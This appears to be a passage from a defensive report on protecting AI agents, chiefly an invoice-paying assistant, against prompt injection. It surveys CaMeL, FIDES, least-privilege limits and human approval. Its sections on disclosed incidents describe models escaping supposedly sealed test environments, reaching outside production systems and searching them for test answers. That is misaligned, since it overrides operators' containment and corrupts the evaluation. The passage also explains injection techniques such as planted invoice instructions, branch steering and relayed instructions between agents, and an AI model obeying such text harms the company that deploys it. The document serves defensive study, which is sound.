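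|---|---|
| 1% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 154 |
| 0.01% | 1,539 |

If 300 attacks have all failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate. At that rate, 16 hostile emails a year are enough for the expected harm of broad access to outweigh its benefits. That is roughly one in 9,000 of the emails and invoices the assistant reads, which total about 146,000 a year.

The true rate may be much lower than the 1% upper bound, so the calculation doesn't prove that the company will lose money. But a test of that size can't justify keeping the broad access either. If the company expected one hostile email a day, it would need about 7,100 attempts without a success to bring the bound below the threshold. At the outside firm's pace, that would take 12 weeks, and the result would cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

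Better models could eventually change the answer. In August 2026, Willison reported on an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in Claude Code, its coding tool. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%, and at that rate 37 hostile emails a year would exceed the threshold. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as a single observation, the bound is 4%, and four emails are enough. Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation. The results made him more determined to run agents without access to anything harmful.

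The number of hostile emails also depends on what the thief could gain. At a 1% success rate, an email that could bring in $200,000 is worth up to $2,000 on average to the sender, and one that could bring in $5,000 is worth at most $50. A thief who learns about the lower limit may well choose another target, so cutting the agent's reach could reduce the number of attacks as well as the loss from each. It would not deter thieves who don't know about the limit.

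The calculation leaves out the 60,000 records. Suppose the same cuts would prevent their disclosure, and that notifying customers and handling complaints would cost $5 a record, or $300,000. The threshold then falls to $30,000 / $495,000 = 0.061 compromises a year. At a 1% success rate, seven hostile emails a year would exceed it.

However, comparing full access with the tightest limit makes an expensive cut look better than it is. The $50,000 daily cap might cost the company $1,000 a year in late payments, but it reduces the worst loss by $150,000, so it is worthwhile even if the company expects only one compromise every 150 years. With the cap in place, confirming each payment saves at most another $45,000 per compromise and still costs $30,000 a year. Confirmation is then worthwhile only if the company expects more than 0.67 compromises a year, which at a 1% success rate means 67 hostile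 emails a year instead of 16. The company should make the cheap cuts first and then recalculate whether the expensive ones are worthwhile.

### When limits drive people elsewhere

Clerks who find the restricted assistant too slow may stop using it. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. If a clerk connects a personal AI assistant to the company mailbox and uses it to prepare payments, the company no longer knows what its agents can reach. The official assistant might be limited to $5,000, while the personal one can pay out as much as the clerk can and leaves no record of what it read.

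Unofficial agents seem to be common. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, commissioned by the security company Token Security, found that most enterprises had agents they had not known about, according to The Paypers. The finding doesn't show how many of these agents exist because official ones were too restricted, and some staff may never have had an official agent.

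Companies can make limits easier to work with. OpenAI recommends telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and granting extra access only for a fixed time. If the accounts assistant stops because it doesn't recognize a bank account, it should name the missing confirmation and put the invoice in a queue that a clerk clears the same day. OpenAI also suggests giving an agent a narrow purpose at first and expanding its access as evidence grows that the limits work.

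Agents currently seem to have too much access more often than too little. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports on a study by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates. Only a third of agents had least-privilege access, but 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Many of these respondents must be wrong, probably because nobody has compared what the agents can do with what the agents need to do.

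Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* covers another survey, in which 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI reported incidents, compared with 17% of those with least-privilege controls. This fits the argument for limiting reach, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused the difference, because an organisation careful enough to restrict its agents probably takes other precautions too. Limiting reach should mainly reduce the harm from each incident, which the survey did not measure.

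### Official advice to keep to low-risk tasks

On May 1, 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop the task.

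This is stricter than OpenAI's advice, which allows an agent's access to grow as the organisation gains evidence that the limits hold. It is also hard to apply literally. The same document recommends temporary credentials and prior human approval for high-impact actions, and an organisation that kept its agents to low-risk tasks would rarely need either. An organisation could reconcile the two pieces of advice by judging a task's risk by what the agent could do with the limits in place. The agencies do not say this, and a cautious reader could take the advice to mean that agents should not handle payments at all.

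The accounts assistant currently fails on either reading because it can reach $200,000 a day and 60,000 records. On the cautious reading, it should match invoices to purchase orders, flag discrepancies and leave every payment to a clerk. On the looser one, it might also pay small invoices to confirmed suppliers, under a daily cap low enough that the company could absorb losing the full amount. The $50,000 cap suits the company's usual volume of payments, but a business that could not afford to lose that much in a day would need a lower one.

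## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

Even with a spending cap and a fixed list of payees, the accounts assistant would still have to read strangers' invoices and make payments, and each invoice would still enter the prompt from which the model chooses its next action. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by redesigning the agent so that the model choosing the actions never sees outside text.

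### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools, and Willison assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

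Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports only that it has finished. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2. It never receives the text of the email or the summary, so instructions hidden in them cannot reach it.

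The quarantined model's answer can go straight to the privileged model only if software can check it first, for example by confirming that it is one of five permitted categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text through would undo the protection. An attacker could also target the clerk with a summary that asks them to paste scrambled text, which might contain the company's data, into a website.

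He also described stricter rules for any model that reads outside text. It should have no tools that an attacker could abuse, and if it also handles private data, it should not be able to produce links or images that point to outside sites. The ban on such images would have closed the route EchoLeak used. But he thought these rules alone would exclude most of what people want from an assistant.

### Six patterns

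In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

| Pattern | Example from the accounts department | What the agent gives up |
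|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a supplier's question to one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to a payment-status page | It never sees the result of an action, so it cannot respond to it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides to read today's invoices and email a summary to the finance director, and only then opens the invoices | It cannot add a step later, and an invoice can still alter the summary |
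| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and software collects the ones that are | It gets only simple answers about each file, and a fake invoice can still pass as a real one |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles an invoice only as $VAR1 | It cannot apply its own judgement to what the invoice says |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program for the job before anything runs | It has to foresee every situation, and an invoice can still alter the values that the program uses |
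| Context minimisation | Software turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question before the model writes a reply | It loses the details of the question |

Context minimisation is meant for attacks in the request itself, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

An assistant that only answered suppliers' routine questions could use the action selector, which would make it immune to injected instructions. An assistant that pays invoices is harder to protect, because it has to use what it reads. The best-known system for jobs like this follows the code-then-execute pattern.

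### How CaMeL handles an invoice

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in Willison's design. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to send a document to the address given in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an attacker who has altered the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though it never read the altered notes.

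*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. A capability here is a tag on a value that records its source and who may read it, unlike the tickets Hardy proposed. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

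Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the next invoice if it matches an open purchase order. CaMeL's planning model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It might write a program like this:

```
invoice = open_attachment(read_next_email())
fields = extract(invoice, ["order number", "amount"])
order = find_open_order(fields.order_number)
if order and fields.amount == order.amount:
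    supplier = find_supplier(order.supplier)
    pay(supplier.account, order.amount)
else:
    ask_clerk(invoice)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks the company's policy before every tool call. The policy allows a payment only if the account number comes from a supplier record that a clerk has confirmed and the amount comes from an approved purchase order.

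The next email contains the $4,800 invoice with hidden instructions to pay a thief's account:

1. The planning model has already written the program, so the hidden text cannot change it.
2. The interpreter opens the attachment and tags its text as coming from an outsider.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts the two fields. In the worst case, it obeys the hidden instructions completely. It still cannot request a payment, and the program has no use for the thief's account number, because it asked only for an order number and an amount.
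4. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the invoice and searches for the order. If the thief made up the order number, the search finds nothing and the invoice goes to a clerk.
5. If the thief somehow knows the number and amount of a genuine open order, the program reaches the payment step. The account and the amount both satisfy the policy, so the interpreter pays the genuine supplier. The company has paid one of its own bills, perhaps too early, and the thief gets nothing.

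The planning model might have written a worse program that took the account number from the invoice. That number would then carry the invoice's tag, and the interpreter would block the payment or require a clerk's approval.

The steps above don't depend on what the hidden text contains. It could be a direct order, a forged message from the finance director, or text that an automated attacker has revised 200 times. In each case it reaches only the second model, which the steps already assume the attacker controls.

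Writing the policy takes some judgement, though. The invoice influenced who got paid, because its order number led to the supplier's account, and whether any payment happened, because the program compared the two amounts. A policy that blocked every payment influenced by an invoice would also block the genuine $1,840 packaging invoice. The company has to decide that looking up an account in its own records makes the account number trustworthy, and accept that a stranger can affect which open order it pays next.

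### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is that the agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. Every tool call must also satisfy any policies the company has set.

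The trusted information includes the tool descriptions. A poisoned description like the ones Invariant Labs wrote would go straight to the planning model, so the guarantee would not cover it. The guarantee also would not help a clerk who pastes a stranger's text into a request.

An attacker who cannot change the program can still supply false facts for it to use. Choi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, with agents running on GPT-5.2. The attack succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, because false data could still fool the model that extracts the values. Ordinary policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, which the researchers traced to a bug that removed the tags during extraction. CaMeL's strict mode, which tracks influence through a program's "if" statements, stopped every attack.

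Summaries are harder to protect. If the finance director asks for a summary of the day's emails, one email could make the second model include a false claim that a supplier has changed banks. The program would still run as written, and the director might act on the claim. A policy could flag the summary as based on outside email, but the director would soon ignore a flag that appeared on every such summary.

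Information can also leak in ways that the tags miss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two such side channels in CaMeL. In the first, a program reveals a secret by not doing something. For example, a program might first mark a customer as "rich", then change this to "not rich" if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program changes nothing, so the interpreter never tags the mark as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, because the planning model would first have to write a program with this flaw.

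The second side channel arises because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. The version of CaMeL that Peters-Gill and colleagues built does not retry, which removes this channel but leaves the first.

Finally, the policies may be wrong. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain them, and that people who get too many requests for approval start to approve everything. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and says he still struggles with rules of this kind. The accounts team would need a policy for each of its 12 tools, and would have to distinguish a supplier's confirmed account number from the comments field in the same record.

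### How much work still gets done

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other researchers have since run it on the same tasks and confirmed that it can stop all the attacks, but they found that agents complete far fewer ordinary tasks with it. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks with no defence and 36.5% with CaMeL in strict mode. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a rival system that completed 59 of the same tasks, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so CaMeL may perform better than their results suggest.

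CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because of its policies. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning the policies on halved the number of tasks it completed. The rest of the loss comes from having to write the whole program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this separately by running CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at planning. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write code that handles the output before seeing any.

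Better planning helps less when the agent must read untrusted text to learn what to do. For example, a supplier might write that its invoices are now on a website where the customer must first register. An ordinary agent could try to register, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks that all require changes of plan. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested, while three of those models completed between 52% and 60% without a defence. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so the result suggests that AgentDojo overstates how useful CaMeL would be in many jobs, although the models tested were fairly old.

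CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences that only add warnings or filters, because it has to generate a long program before it starts.

CaMeL gives a company little extra protection against familiar attacks. AgentDojo's ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, according to Choi and colleagues. CaMeL's benefit is protection against attacks that no benchmark includes, so comparing success rates on old attacks will make it seem not to be worth its drawbacks.

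### Planning one step at a time

Microsoft's system, FIDES, lets the agent change its plan in some cases. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) first separates data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contain, from data-dependent tasks, where the agent has to look at some results before it can choose the next step.

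FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can see trusted results. When a tool returns untrusted text, the system stores the text in a variable, as in Willison's design. The planning model can then send a question about the text to a model without tools, which answers in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. The planning model can also open the text, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks any tool that could do harm.

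With this design, the accounts assistant could read one of the company's own purchase orders, notice that the goods were due in two deliveries, and decide to check the delivery records. CaMeL's program would have to include that check from the start. Neither system could safely follow a stranger's emailed instructions to register on a website.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The policies evidently applied to the basic agent too, because with them switched off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent. Costa and colleagues also found that without policies, every design they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to practical attacks.

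Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES deliberately leaves some routes untracked. For example, it does not track secrets that affect which step the agent takes next. An optional setting also lets very short answers through, on the grounds that a yes or no can carry little information. Its developers left this setting off in their tests, and the accounts team should do the same for payments. The question "Has the finance director approved this invoice?" needs only a yes or no, but a false yes could cost $4,800.

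### Later versions

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends these designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is difficult because such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In the paper's design, the planning model writes a program covering everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

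On tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved with no defence, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. Programs for web tasks usually include a step that closes any cookie notice. The researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent, following its program exactly, clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here, because a rule can judge an action like "pay this account" but not "click at this point on the screen", whose effect depends on what is displayed there. The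 researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both. A company that wants these protections should therefore give its agent tools with specific functions instead of control of a screen.

Companies that use several agents face a different problem, because one agent can pass an attacker's instruction to another as part of a request. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL without policies. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained this instruction, in its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planning model added the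 email to the outsider to its program.

Their solution is to send the request and the data separately, with software that stops any tool's output from entering the request. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. On the maintenance tasks, the change lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. If the accounts assistant ever passes work to a purchasing agent, the company will need something similar.

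*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) looks for policy violations before anything runs. It converts the planning model's program into a map of every route the program could take, then checks the map against the rules. One sample rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If a route breaks a rule, the checker returns that route and the planning model can try to repair the program. The method doesn't work out how many times a loop will run, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

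Garby and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee than CaMeL's. They designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to show that untrusted data cannot affect what the agent visibly does, except by preventing it from finishing. This would rule out branch steering, but it would also stop an agent from paying an invoice because the amount matches. The language therefore lets a programmer mark a value as trusted, and a reviewer can find every place where a programmer has done so. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

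### Redesigning the agent or removing access

If an agent's job doesn't require it to both read outside text and act, removing one of those abilities is simpler than using any of these designs. For example, an assistant that only flags discrepancies for a clerk doesn't need a payment tool, and leaving the tool out means the company can't make a mistake in the policy that would control it.

A redesign makes sense when the job needs both, the steps are predictable, and the company can look up the sensitive values in its own records. Paying invoices against purchase orders meets all three conditions. Confirming every payment would cost $30,000 a year. A CaMeL-style program that safely handled 80% of the payments and sent the rest to a clerk would save $24,000 of that. If it could handle only 36.5%, the completion rate in the strict AgentDojo test, it would save about $11,000, which might not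 cover the cost of building and maintaining it.

For this job, the company may not need a planning model. The request is the same every day, so a programmer could write the eight-line program once, have a colleague review it, and use a language model only to extract the order number and amount. That would give the same protection from hidden instructions, with no risk that a planning model writes a careless program. CaMeL and FIDES are more useful when the requests vary, such as when a clerk asks the assistant to find and remind suppliers that have not yet sent their September invoices.

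Fixed plans are a poor choice for open-ended work, such as resolving a dispute with a supplier over several weeks of emails. Each reply may call for a step that nobody planned, and an agent free to take that step is again open to manipulation. A company could let an assistant read the emails and draft replies, but a clerk should decide which replies to send and what to pay.

A company that adopts one of these designs should still keep the spending cap and the list of payees in its payment system. If a bug like the one Choi and colleagues found let false data past the policies, the payment system would still refuse to pay an account that no clerk had confirmed.

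## Checking that the limits hold

The main objection to relying on limits is that an agent's reach may be as hard to list as the attacks on it.

The objection has some theoretical support. In the 1970s, computer scientists proved that no algorithm can work out, for every possible set of access rules, whether somebody could eventually gain a permission that nobody meant to give them. But for some simpler kinds of rules, a program can find the answer quickly. A company therefore has a better chance of knowing what an agent can reach if the agent has five tools and fixed permissions than if it can create accounts and pass on its access.

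### How companies underestimate reach

#### Tools that are harmless alone

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that are less safe when used together. One runs commands but blocks any that contain a forbidden word, such as the command for deleting files. The other saves text to a file. An attacker can use the second tool to save the forbidden command in a file and the first to run that file, because the first tool doesn't check the file's contents.

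The researchers searched 10,121 MCP servers, the programs that supply agents with tools, and reported 8,422 possible chains of this kind. Most are unconfirmed, but 19 of the 20 they tried by hand worked. None of the 19 worked with the last tool alone, so a company that reviewed its tools one at a time could easily have missed the danger.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. The accounts assistant's original 12 tools form 132 ordered pairs, and the five it keeps after the cuts form 20. One of the pairs the cuts removed was editing a supplier's bank details and then paying that supplier, two routine actions that together could send money to a thief.

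#### Connectors that change after approval

OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may later gain the ability to change data, and this happens often. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. Across successive releases, the servers added 907 tools and changed the inputs of existing tools 1,197 times. After 580 of those changes, every old request still worked, so users would have had no reason to notice. But 412 of the 580 let the tool accept something new.

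Many of these additions were minor, but the researchers judged that at least 76 affected an input with security consequences, such as where data goes. Most of those came from six servers. In one case, a tool that ran commands began letting the agent choose which program would interpret them. The researchers also surveyed eight products that connect agents to tools or scan the tools for problems. They found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more, though they could not tell for two.

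A company could require approval for every change to a tool's inputs. In this sample, that would have meant about two approvals per update, which seems manageable for a company with a few connectors. But it would miss changes in what a tool does with the same inputs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request to GitHub's connector that creates a public repository in one version and a private one in the next. It also reports connectors whose behaviour changed while the relevant description stayed the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that the public registry of MCP servers keeps no history of tool definitions, so the registry is little help.

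#### Permitted channels that carry data out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and recipient are approved and the file name is ordinary, but the report contains invoice data that the user had said must not be sent outside.

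The accounts assistant has a less obvious channel in the payment reference, which the supplier can read. If each reference holds 140 characters, 40 payments a day can carry 5,600 characters out of the company. A dishonest supplier could receive a competitor's prices in the reference of a $1 payment, and neither the list of 900 confirmed accounts nor the spending cap would prevent it.

#### Flaws in the isolation itself

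In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems from test environments the companies believed were sealed off. No outsider had manipulated the models. The companies were measuring how well the models could break into computers, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so.

OpenAI (2026) had thought its models could reach only one thing outside the test environment, an internal service for installing software. The models exploited flaws, some of them previously unknown, to get from there to the open internet, other parts of OpenAI's research systems, and the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test.

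OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the environment had left a connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

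Anyone who had tried to load an outside web page from inside Anthropic's environment would have discovered the open connection. OpenAI's problem was much harder to find. It took a skilled search for unknown flaws, which few companies could afford to run on every system they use. The accounts assistant cannot run code, so it has far fewer ways to attack its surroundings than these models had. A company whose agent can run code should plan for the isolation to fail, and keep payment credentials and customer records off any system the agent might break into.

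### Testing as if the agent were already compromised

A company can test an agent's reach without knowing any attacks. It assumes that an attack has already succeeded, lets a tester make the worst requests that the agent's access allows, and records which of them take effect. For the accounts assistant, the test might go as follows:

1. The team sets up a copy of the assistant's systems with the same permissions and limits as the real ones, but with a fake bank.
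2. It removes the model and gives the tester the assistant's tools and credentials.
3. The tester asks each system what the credentials permit, instead of relying on the company's own records.
4. The tester tries harmful requests singly, repeatedly and in combination, including requests just inside and just outside each limit.
5. The team checks the results in the bank statement and the mail server's log, because a tool can report an error after an action has gone through.

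The limits can be tested without the model because the payment system receives the same request whether it comes from an attacker's email, a forged record or a tester. Ameur and colleagues tested limits on connectors this way, with a simple script that always obeyed the planted instruction. OpenAI advises following a harmful request all the way to the affected system to confirm that the limit works there.

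After the cuts, the assistant has five tools. It can pay 900 confirmed accounts, up to $5,000 at a time and $50,000 a day, and can open one supplier record per invoice. The test might produce these results:

| The tester's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay $4,800 to an unknown account | The payment system refuses |
| Pay $5,001 to a confirmed supplier | The payment system refuses |
| Open a supplier record unrelated to the current invoice | The record system refuses |
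| Make eleven payments of $5,000 in one day | Ten go through |
| Make ten payments of $5,000 just before midnight and ten just after | All 20 go through |
| Send an email using the mailbox credential | The email goes out |
| Copy a line from an old email into a payment reference | The supplier receives it |
| Pay the $1,840 packaging invoice twice | Both payments go through |
| Pay an invoice a month before it is due | The payment goes through |

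The main limits hold, but the team has found three gaps. One is that the cap resets at midnight, so a clerk who checks the bank statement every morning could find $100,000 gone instead of $50,000. The payment system should apply the cap to any 24-hour period.

The company also removed the assistant's email tool, but the assistant's credential still has permission to send email. A compromised assistant has no tool for using this permission, but somebody who stole the credential could use it. The credential also gives access to years of old correspondence, which the team overlooked when it counted the 60,000 records. The team should replace the credential with one that can only read new invoices. The payment system should also generate the payment reference from the purchase order number, so that the assistant cannot write anything in that field.

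The last two requests in the table cause harm without breaking any rule. The daily cap leaves room for 27 payments of $1,840, so the assistant could pay the packaging supplier once correctly and 26 times by mistake, with duplicates totaling $47,840. An honest supplier would return the money. If each refund took a clerk half an hour at $36 an hour, recovering all 26 payments would cost about $470, but a supplier that went bankrupt first might never repay them. The payment system can prevent most of this by refusing to pay the same purchase order twice.

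Early payments are harder to rule out, because companies sometimes have good reason to pay early. Paying $50,000 of bills 30 days early would cost about $250 in interest at 6% a year. The company could afford that, unless it needed the $50,000 for wages that week.

This test covers only the requests that the tester thinks of, and only a very skilled tester could have used it to find OpenAI's unknown flaws. It also doesn't cover harm done by misleading people, such as a false summary that persuades a clerk to pay a thief by hand. But the tester has a manageable number of limits to try, and each result applies to every attack that ends in the same request.

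### Asking a person to approve

Many companies deal with the remaining risk by having the agent ask a person before it acts. This works only if the person examines the request, and several experiments suggest that people often don't.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

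An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Still, the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session.

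People outside the software industry did somewhat better, on a different task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these unrequested actions. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since nearly everyone was happy for the agent to phone the airport. Still, setting the rules did not make people stricter.

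Attacks are even harder to identify when the agent itself is misleading the user. In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that only 2.7% correctly identified such an attack.

Having the clerk confirm each of the accounts assistant's payments would limit the loss to $5,000 only if the clerk noticed the first wrong one. If the clerk notices each wrong payment with probability c, an average of 1/c go through before the clerk stops the assistant. If c is 13.6%, that is 7.4 payments, or about $36,800 without the daily cap. A clerk checking payments may be more careful than a tester checking commands. But a clerk who misses one wrong payment may also miss the next for the same reason, which would raise the average loss.

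Approval seems to work better for a few important decisions than for a stream of routine ones. The coding agent's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although people can reject a plan because they prefer another. The accounts team could let routine payments under the cap go through without approval and have the clerk review rare changes that are hard to undo, such as adding an account to the confirmed list.

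The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a compromised assistant could decide that its payment to a thief was routine. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that requiring approval also has no effect on actions that the rules allow without it.

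### What the approver needs to see

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They divided 80 people among four versions of it and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
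| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two versions may be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and organising the facts made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

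Hossain and colleagues recommend that the screen repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link each claim to its evidence. The details of the action should come from the system's own records, since a compromised agent could describe a payment to a thief as a refund to a customer.

Kodathala and colleagues apply a precedent from European payment rules to agents. When a customer approves a remote payment, the approval code must be tied to the amount and payee the customer saw, and changing either makes the code invalid. An approval for $1,840 to the packaging supplier therefore can't be used to send $4,800 to someone else.

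If the accounts assistant tried to pay the packaging invoice a second time, the approval screen might show: "Pay $1,840 to the packaging supplier for order 5512. The company already paid this order in full on Tuesday." The payment system would supply both sentences. A clerk would be much more likely to catch the duplicate with this message than if the screen showed "Process invoice?"

But if the payment system has a record that the company has already paid, it can refuse the payment without involving a person. Hossain and colleagues also tried using their records to block actions automatically. For one agent, this reduced the share of harmful actions that took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. A company should use software to enforce any rule that software can check, and ask a person only when the decision takes judgement.

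### Noticing harm and recovering from it

OpenAI received several warnings before its models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

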